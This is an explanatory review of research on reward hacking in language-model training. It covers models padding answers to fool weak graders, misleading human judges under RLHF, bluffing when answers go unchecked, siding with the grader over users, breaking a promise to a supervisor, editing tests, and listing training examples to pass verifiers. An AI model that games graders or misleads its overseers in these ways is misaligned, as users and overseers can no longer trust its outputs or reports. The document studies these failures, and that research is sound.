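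The version with the format penalty learned faster at first but finished with an average of 0.466 points out of 2, compared with 0.709 without the penalty. It also wrote less. The researchers suggest that it learned the structure quickly but explored fewer ways of reasoning, which made its summaries less useful. Ending the turn may also have contributed, because the model could no longer recover from a mistake. The experiment did not separate this effect from that of the lost point.

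Even without the penalty, an answer with mismatched tags earned nothing, and this was enough to produce a temporary shortcut. Around step 150, the model began to search less while its reward kept rising. Zhou and colleagues think it was taking fewer actions to avoid format errors, which led to well-formed answers based on too little information. After about step 200, it searched more again and its reward rose faster. A shortcut can therefore appear under outcome grading and later disappear without a change to the grader, provided that better answers still earn more.

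In other experiments, removing format checks made models worse. Jiao and colleagues trained a model to judge pairs of responses. It had to choose a few criteria, write an initial analysis of both responses and then examine them again before giving a verdict. It lost 10 points for a wrong verdict and 100 for a malformed response. When the researchers removed the format checks, the model gave verdicts without reasoning and its accuracy fell.

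These checks required the model to write an analysis before its verdict, rather than only put tags around an answer. The model could then use that text as working memory for the decision. The checks could not ensure that the analysis was correct or that the model used it. In the increasing-subsequence experiment, for example, the model filled the required space with useless Python code. But if a task benefits from written steps and the outcome reward lets the model drop them, a format requirement can keep the steps available for training to improve.

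In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used format rewards while training small models on competition mathematics with a mixture of prompt templates. Some templates called for reasoning in tags, some for a separate check of the work and some for free-form reasoning. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and, when the template set a format, up to 1 more for following it.

When the researchers kept the templates but removed the format rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ignored most of the instructions and went back to free-form reasoning. Its accuracy was consistently lower than with the format rewards, and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps. With the rewards, the model was still improving after more than 2,000 steps. The researchers believe the rewards helped because the variety of responses kept the model from adapting too closely to one prompt. The comparison does not show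 that a format reward would help in ordinary training with a single template, where it would make the responses more alike.

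## What do models learn when the grader is a judge that can be persuaded?

A program can check tags or a number much more easily than the soundness of an argument, so developers often use a person or another model to judge arguments. A judge that doesn't know the right answer has to rely on signs of correctness, such as clear steps, supporting evidence and a confident conclusion. The model being trained can learn to produce those signs even when its answer is wrong.

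Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time has 65% of its answers accepted. If it learns to make its wrong answers look good enough that the judge accepts 70% of them, its acceptance rate rises to 80%. To gain as much through accuracy alone, it would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 80%.

### Citing everything

Developers use judges when they have no exact score, so it is hard to tell how accurate a judge is. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task with an exact score and trained models using weaker graders.

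In their task, a set of rules decides whether to allow or block an action, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can work out every smallest set of features that fixes the decision whatever the others are. The exact score combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that matter, with recall $R$, the share of such a set that the model cited:

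$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

It also subtracts points for excessive length or a wrong decision. If three features matter and the model cites those three and five others, its precision is 0.375, its recall is 1 and its $F_1$ is about 0.55.

The researchers weakened this check in seven ways and trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps under each. The table shows the exact score on 96 held-out cases, which was 0.731 before training. Where a grader has two numbers, they come from two runs.

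| Grader | Weakness | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Noise | Misreads each feature's status 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
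| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model as judge | A language model reads which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the weak grader's score reached 0.940 on the held-out cases while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing about eight features where three mattered. Adding features can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so the weak grader did not penalise the padding. The recall-only grader did not penalise extra features either, and training with it also led to padding.

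The decision-only grader failed differently. Nearly every output had the right decision, so the rewards in a group were usually equal, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

The model judge did no measurable harm in the single run, but it only had to identify the features that an explanation cited, and a program did the rest of the scoring. Persuasion is a much greater risk when the judge has to decide whether an explanation is good.

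Before training, the researchers measured how often each grader ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The decision-only grader did so 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and the sufficiency grader did so 21% of the time. Ranking errors did more damage when the grader was optimistic, meaning it scored explanations above their true value on average. An optimistic grader can reward a bad habit that the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes some of the training signal.

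In ten further runs with different software, the sufficiency grader always left the model worse than the exact check did, but the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller gap, and none accounted for it.

The model also padded its answers on real access policies it had not seen. There it earned the highest $F_1$ of any model tested, 0.779, because about 70% of the features it cited were relevant. Padding is a shortcut only where many features are irrelevant, and elsewhere even a score that includes precision can fail to expose it.

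### Confident movement through a maze

A judge asked for an overall verdict did much worse in *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to solve mazes by generating a video of a ball moving from start to goal. One version used Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a small model that can process video, to judge whether the video solved the maze. Another used a program that tracked the ball and compared its path with the best one.

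On regular mazes, the model exactly followed the best path 33.3% of the time before this training. Training with the checkable reward raised that to 61.1%, while training with the judge reduced it to 11.1%. The model trained with the judge learned to show the ball moving smoothly along wrong paths. In one example, the judge gave a perfect score to a video with visible glitches and wrote that it had none.

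The comparison used one fairly weak judge, so it doesn't show how a better one would do. The programmed check could also be exploited. A model could score well on the path by removing walls from later frames, so the reward included a term for keeping the maze unchanged.

### When the judge is a person

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate human ratings, then trains the language model to score well with it. The paper distinguishes the true reward, the reward people give, and the automatic reward used in training. If the automatic reward shares people's weaknesses, a model that exploits it may also learn to mislead people.

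In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on ratings of such arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot responses. In the second task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which were meant to resemble the simple tests people tend to write. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

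| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

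However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the question task. It cut the passages given to the language model so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they had no way to recognise the right answer.

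Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they withheld the missing text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the original pattern. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific version or the programming experiment, where the software had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

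The original human ratings are still evidence that people accepted more wrong answers after training. But the question task shows what happens when a grader cannot see the facts, and it is weak evidence of how often ordinary human feedback has this effect. The programming result is less affected by these problems, although its training reward came from two simple tests rather than a judge.

### When bluffing pays

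A grader can also reward one particular answer without checking it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function failed, which a program could check, or it could answer "correct", which tests can never fully confirm. The reward was $b$ for "correct" without any check, $r$ for "buggy" with a valid failing input, and zero for "buggy" with an invalid one.

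On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the chance that the failing input is valid. If $k$ of the $n$ outputs in a group are bluffs, the expected advantage of an honest attempt is

$$\frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

so training should favour honesty when $pr/b$ is above 1. One of their models started with $p = 0.735$, so $r$ would have to be more than 1.36 times $b$. This assumes a version of GRPO that does not divide by the spread of the rewards. With that division, the threshold for another of their models would fall to $r = b$.

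The researchers tested the rule on code, on logic puzzles and on mathematics problems where the model could say "I don't know". Every run above the threshold ended with honesty above 20%. Most runs well below it collapsed, but some just below it recovered because the model got better at honest attempts during training. The researchers call this a race because $p$ has to rise before bluffs crowd out honest attempts.

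To test this explanation, they used a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random. Its average reward initially matched the real check's, but it gave no extra reward for valid evidence. At $pr/b = 0.95$ on the logic puzzles, all four runs with the real check first became less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed. With the real check, $p$ had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted $pr/b$ above 1.

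Runs slightly above the threshold became less honest at first, because rewarding the answer "correct" on functions that really are correct also makes a model more likely to give that answer on buggy ones. Setting the reward for "buggy" too high made the models call more correct functions buggy. At $pr/b = 3$, the two code models labelled only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct after training, down from 80% and 74%.

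On the logic puzzles, a probe trained before reinforcement learning still gave the two kinds of puzzle clearly different scores in ten collapsed models, so these bluffing models had not simply lost the ability to tell the two kinds apart. But the scores had shifted, and with its original cutoff the probe misclassified most of the puzzles in which the model bluffed. The models were small and were deliberately rewarded for bluffing, so the experiment shows when bluffing wins but not how common it is.

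### Learning what the grader wants

Padding and bluffing can both be fixed habits. A model could cite eight features every time without representing the grader at all. It might instead learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for an odd number, but the model answered 4 because a note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

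A single example like that could come from confusion about the instructions, so the researchers taught models different things about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one way of writing Python and users preferred another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies follow the grader, each will use the style its documents say the grader prefers more often than the other copy does. The documents give users the opposite preference because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader wants.

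They applied this test to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

The largest effect was on honesty. To finish one task, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it did so, depending on what the documents said the grader rewarded.

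| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late-stage model already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any documents. The main change came from the documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty, which suggests that the model's honesty depended heavily on the reward it expected. These results come from one training run, and the trend was weaker on some coding tests. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later stages absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for the trend.

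They also tested two models that another group had trained on coding tasks, where the models had learned to earn reward by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to do so seems to have come with a broader tendency to please the grader, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

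### Why the difference matters when the grader changes

A narrow rule depends on features of the task. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests in a program, or to pad explanations, should keep doing so after the grader changes, until new rewards weaken the habit. A reward-seeking model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, so it can change as soon as those beliefs do, without further reward training.

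For example, suppose a model has learned to pad explanations under the sufficiency grader and then comes to expect the new grader to penalise irrelevant features. If padding is a fixed habit, the model will still cite eight features, but if it tailors its explanations to the grader, it will cite only the three that matter, provided it can identify them. Arunkumar and colleagues did not run this test, so their results don't show which of the two their model learned.

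The two also fail on different tests. Five-digit sums expose the rounding rule but may not expose a reward-seeking model that can do column addition and expects an exact check, since it will probably get them right. The same model might give a quick estimate with a convincing explanation if it expects a judge that doesn't redo the sum. To detect this, researchers have to keep the question the same and change which kind of grader the model expects.

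## Can a grader that accepts only correct final answers still teach a shortcut?

Confident wording has no effect on a program that compares a final answer with a stored one. But the program only checks the questions it has answers for, and many methods can answer all of those correctly.

Suppose a model sees ten trains, each marked as eastbound or westbound, and has to find the rule behind the markings. Another ten trains, unmarked, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of directions. If no two trains are alike, each combination fits some rule that also gets the marked trains right. A perfect score on the marked trains therefore doesn't show which of these rules the model found, or whether it found a rule at all.

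### A rule or a list of names

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used a task of this kind to look for shortcuts. Each question gives the direction of several trains and properties of their cars, such as color. The model has to write the shortest logical rule that is true of every eastbound train and no westbound train.

In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can also answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". A verifier that only checks whether the answer gives each train the right direction accepts both answers.

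The question contains the directions, so a model can copy them into a list for any set of trains and earn full reward every time, without remembering anything from training. But the list is useless for a train that isn't on it.

Helff and colleagues tell the two apart by checking the model's answer again after renaming every train and car but keeping properties such as "red" the same.

| Answer | Original names (train0, train1) | New names (t1, t2) |
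|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Passes | Passes |
| train0 goes east, train1 goes west | Passes | Fails, because train0 no longer exists |

An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones. The test needs only the model's output, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret. It also exposes lists that look like rules. For instance, GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars it listed by name.

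The test would miss a list that describes each train instead of naming it, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car and two short ones, or a blue car and a long one, or ...", because the descriptions still fit after the trains are renamed. Only testing the list on new trains would reveal the problem.

### Which models wrote lists

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. The hardest tasks are the 250 in the top five levels. The table shows some of the results.

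| Model | Reward training with a verifier | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest tasks solved with a valid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Presumed | 84 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | Presumed | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | Presumed | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | Presumed | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | Yes | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 32B | Yes | 0 | 2% |
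| Ministral-3 14B | No | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4.5 | Presumed not | 0 | 2% |

Lists were much more common on hard tasks, with 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano wrote nearly three quarters of them, but the pattern holds without it. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5-nano found a valid rule 3% of the time and wrote a list another 74% of the time. A verifier that accepted lists would therefore give it a score of about 77%, well above GPT-5's.

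Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use extra reasoning to discover shortcuts. GPT-5-mini did produce more lists at high effort than at low effort, but the number of tasks it solved with a valid rule rose by roughly 250, about three times the increase in lists.

The paper concludes that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, because none of the other models produced any. This is weak evidence about the cause, since the models also differ in size, data and ability, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two Olmo-3 models that certainly had this training wrote no lists. Comparing Olmo-3 32B with Olmo-3.1 32B is more informative, because the newer model had the same kind of reward training for longer, but 13 lists in 1,000 tasks is a small effect.

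### Changing only the verifier

Much better evidence comes from two training runs that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model and differed only in their verifier. One run used the verifier that accepts lists, and the other used a verifier that checks the answer after renaming. Helff and colleagues scored both runs with both verifiers, and the maximum reward was 10.

With the verifier that accepts lists, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score with the original names kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap between them was about 3.5 points. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

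So a verifier that never accepts a wrong direction can still teach a shortcut. The model seems to have first improved at finding rules and later turned to lists. The score after renaming levelled off instead of collapsing, which suggests that the model mostly used lists to earn extra reward on tasks where it had no valid rule, though the averages aren't enough to confirm this. The experiment tested only one small model on one family of tasks, so it doesn't show how often ordinary reward training produces this result.

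A similar comparison for programming found much less harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixed the analysis plan in advance and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

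The weak tests did reward wrong programs. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests, about 48% were wrong, while the others failed for reasons such as faulty tests. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that passed them failed the stronger ones, so only programs that failed the stronger tests received positive advantage.

But the share of these wrong programs among the rewarded ones barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Training with the weak tests lowered accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2 percentage points, and the analysis ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. Two other small models also showed no growth in the share of wrong programs and no large loss of accuracy.

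The difference may come from how widely each shortcut applies. Copying the directions works on every train task, so each success makes the same strategy more likely on the next one. A wrong program that passes three tests usually exploits a gap in those tests, which doesn't help with other tasks. Neither paper tests this explanation, and a larger model or a much longer run might still find a general way to exploit weak tests.

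### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A model's written working might show the method it used. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether that working affects the model's answer and whether a reader could get the answer from it.

They call the first measure the causal importance of reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token in turn and make the model answer immediately. At each cut, they compare the probability of the model's original answer with its probability after the full reasoning, then average the differences:

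$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning, $p_k$ is the answer's probability after the first $k$ of them, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The score is zero if a model gives 627 a probability of 0.9 before it writes anything and that probability never changes, and high if the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 near the end.

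The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning, uses a separate model, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o-mini to infer it from what remains, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because the reasoning can leave out steps that GPT-4o-mini can fill in.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 automatically checkable tasks, rewarding only the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

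On geometry problems, for example, the model learned to write out concrete calculations, such as the slopes of lines and the point where they meet, and both scores rose. On a task that required a series of changes to a grid of numbers, it got more answers right, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Similarly, the model trained on the increasing-subsequence puzzle stopped writing out its reasoning when only the length earned reward.

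To check whether the text was needed, the researchers also trained the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to write reasoning was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. These results support the measure of causal importance. The support is useful because the measure would give a low score to a model that works out the answer in the first tenth of its text and spends the rest checking it, even though the model needed that first tenth.

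A low causal importance score shows that the answer did not depend on the text the model wrote, but not that the model used a heuristic internally. If the two-layer model that Bai and colleagues taught to multiply had first written text and then ignored it, its score would have been zero, even though it did the full calculation internally. A model that writes out the rounding rule and follows it would score high, despite using a shortcut.

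Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero and, before reward training, fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. Without these examples, causal importance ended around 0.05 and sufficiency below 0.1. With 64 examples, they reached about 0.4 and 0.65. Accuracy stalled at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50 to 63% with larger sets of examples. The original model probably produced useful reasoning too rarely for the reward to reinforce it, although the examples also taught it something about how to solve the tasks.

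The other remedy needs no examples and adds the score for causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for a correct answer. Raising one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. That is somewhat surprising, because at the researchers' preferred weight for sufficiency, a wrong answer with self-contained reasoning gets the same reward as a right answer with vague reasoning. A model could also raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the researchers still found an improvement after removing such repetitions.

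### Right answers from invalid steps

Even reasoning that a model does use can be wrong and still lead to the right answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model with a reward for the final answer only, then examined its solutions to competition problems. They sorted the flaws in solutions with right answers into six types.

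| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all numbers | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the right value after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Treating a triangle as equilateral | 18 |
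| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the size of x | 15 |

Crossing out the sixes is a shortcut, because it gives the wrong answer for almost any other fraction. Dividing by x without checking that x is nonzero is a gap in an otherwise sound method. The two flaws therefore suggest very different performance on other problems.

Miracle steps are the most puzzling because the right value appears with no apparent derivation. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They think the model had probably memorised many of these answers, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

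Finding the correct answer among the model's 64 candidates is also fairly weak evidence that the model memorized it, because a few heuristics can narrow an answer down about as far, as with 48 × 39. For one competition problem whose answer was 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which look more like estimates than memories. The researchers argue against estimation as the explanation because the model did about as well on problems whose answers are formulas, where estimates help less.

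### How common are they?

Estimates of how often solutions with right answers are flawed vary widely because researchers disagree about what counts as a flaw. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge solutions from three open models and found flaws in 20 to 40% of those with right answers. Their tests also showed that many such judges are too strict and object to things like an unsimplified fraction. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts wrong steps instead. In 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong.

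Earlier models did much worse on Olympiad problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a manual analysis in which only 12.5% of o1's right answers, and none of DeepSeek-R1's, came with fully correct reasoning.

Newer models do much better, at least on physics. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to very hard questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The final answer was right in 154, and 24 of those contained a false step. In 22 of the 24, the error was in an abandoned or repaired attempt, a side remark, or a calculation that didn't affect the answer. The other two reached the right answer through an argument that failed.

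One of those questions was about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the instrument's vibrations, including whether a particular resonance frequency goes up or down. The model answered "down" and gave a decrease in amplitude as the reason. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

Two failures in 154 is a low rate, but Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as false just because the model gave no justification for it. Their count would therefore miss many miracle steps and many rules generalised from a few cases. The result is good evidence that these models rarely rely on false statements to reach the right answer, but it doesn't show how often they leave steps unjustified.

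### When does the reward favour valid reasoning?

Since valid reasoning usually works more often than invalid reasoning, rewarding only final answers might be enough to encourage it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a result of this kind for GRPO with large groups. Let $p$ be the share of a model's solutions with valid reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that a valid solution ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for an invalid one. The average advantages are

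$$A_{\text{valid}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{invalid}} = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Valid reasoning has the higher average advantage whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. The table shows what happens when 40% of solutions are valid and 90% of those end in the right answer.

| Invalid solutions that end in the right answer | Advantage of valid reasoning | Advantage of invalid reasoning |
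|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.72 | −0.48 |
| 85% | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| 95% | −0.12 | +0.08 |

The reward strongly discourages invalid reasoning that usually gives wrong answers, but barely discourages it when it is right almost as often as valid reasoning, and encourages it when it is right more often. This last case could arise if a model has memorised an answer but often makes mistakes when working it out. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to give the right answer.

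Question format also matters. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that flawed reasoning succeeds even more often when the wrong options are easy to rule out.

The reward also selects among invalid solutions. Those that end in the right answer become more common relative to those that don't, which pushes $\beta$ up. This makes it doubtful that $\beta$ will fall during training, as Wen and colleagues expect.

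Their experiments mostly support their optimism. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a reward-trained version of it, using a stricter pass@k that counts a correct answer only if a judge model also rates the reasoning as valid. The trained version scored higher at every k up to 1,024 on two sets of recent competition problems, but it had little or no advantage on three other benchmarks.

In one training run, the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained flaws. Because almost every answer now earned full reward, further training could do little to remove them. Ding and colleagues found that in a smaller model, the share of correct answers with flawed solutions stayed at about 30% throughout training, even as accuracy rose.

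To test whether the answer-only reward was preserving those flaws, Ding and colleagues trained the model again and treated right answers with flawed reasoning as wrong. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on competition problems. They conclude that flawed solutions help a model early on, when it can't yet produce fully correct ones, and hold it back later.

Mang and colleagues made a similar comparison, replacing the answer-only reward with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution. A model gave the score using a checklist for each problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected conditions from 232 to 113, while harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote longer solutions. The share of problems from one competition with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the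 checklists and judged the final solutions, which could have favoured the new reward, but a manual check found no such bias.

These experiments show that an answer-only reward can leave flaws that another reward would reduce. But scoring the steps can also create a new shortcut. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the share of steps before the first error, the model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest.

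## Does reward training build new procedures or strengthen what the model already had?

Reward training works on outputs that the model produces itself, so it always starts from something the model can do at least occasionally. If a model uses column addition in one answer out of ten, training can raise that to nine out of ten without teaching the model anything about addition. Training might also build a new procedure by joining steps that the model had never combined. Both changes raise the score, but the difference matters for shortcuts because pretraining leaves a model with many heuristics, and training that mainly strengthens existing behaviour can strengthen those too.

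### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open mathematics model, with several rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which it solved 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the stored answer | 29.1 |
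| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching that most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though a coin toss contains no information about which answers are right. The effect depended heavily on the model, and also on the test. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained nothing or got worse with the random, format and incorrect rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

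Much of the gain on MATH-500 came from a method the model already used, writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

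Shao and colleagues got a similar effect without any training by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. If one sentence can improve the first model this much, that model already had the ability, and the random reward mostly changed how often it used it.

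Correct rewards seem to do something more. With them, the model used more code at first, then less as its plain-language answers improved. In another test, the researchers withheld the reward from every answer that contained Python, and the format reward stopped helping while the correct reward still did. The gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points may therefore come from different changes in the model.

Some of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this concern about several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing their starting scores with official or standardised results. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the chat template, the fixed markers that frame a prompt as a conversation. Most of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model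 back to that level.

### How a coin toss can push in one direction

With random rewards, an output is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO, and made this their main explanation in the 2026 revision of their paper.

Clipping limits how far one batch of outputs can move a token's probability, often to 20% above or below its old value. Once the probability passes a limit, only updates that move it back towards its old value have an effect, which means penalties above the upper limit and rewards below the lower one.

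For a very likely token, the upper limit has no effect. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never gets the downward push at that limit, but it can still get the upward push at its lower limit of 0.68. A token at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6. Over many updates, random rewards can therefore make a model's most likely choices even more likely. This helps if those choices tend to be good, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's code was.

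*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the training method. Two methods that follow the average reward without clipping left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy flat under random rewards and raised it only under correct ones. GRPO and the older PPO, which both use clipping, could move accuracy a long way in either direction. One GRPO run improved the model, and another with a different random seed made it worse. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards whichever had been more likely at the start.

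Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That comparison is not decisive, because the unclipped part averages out under random rewards, and a small correction that always points the same way can add up over hundreds of steps.

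Their training runs are better evidence. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues had seen no reliable gain without clipping, but they found that such runs vary widely and that some improve by chance. So clipping can bias the training, but it is probably not the only source of the gains.

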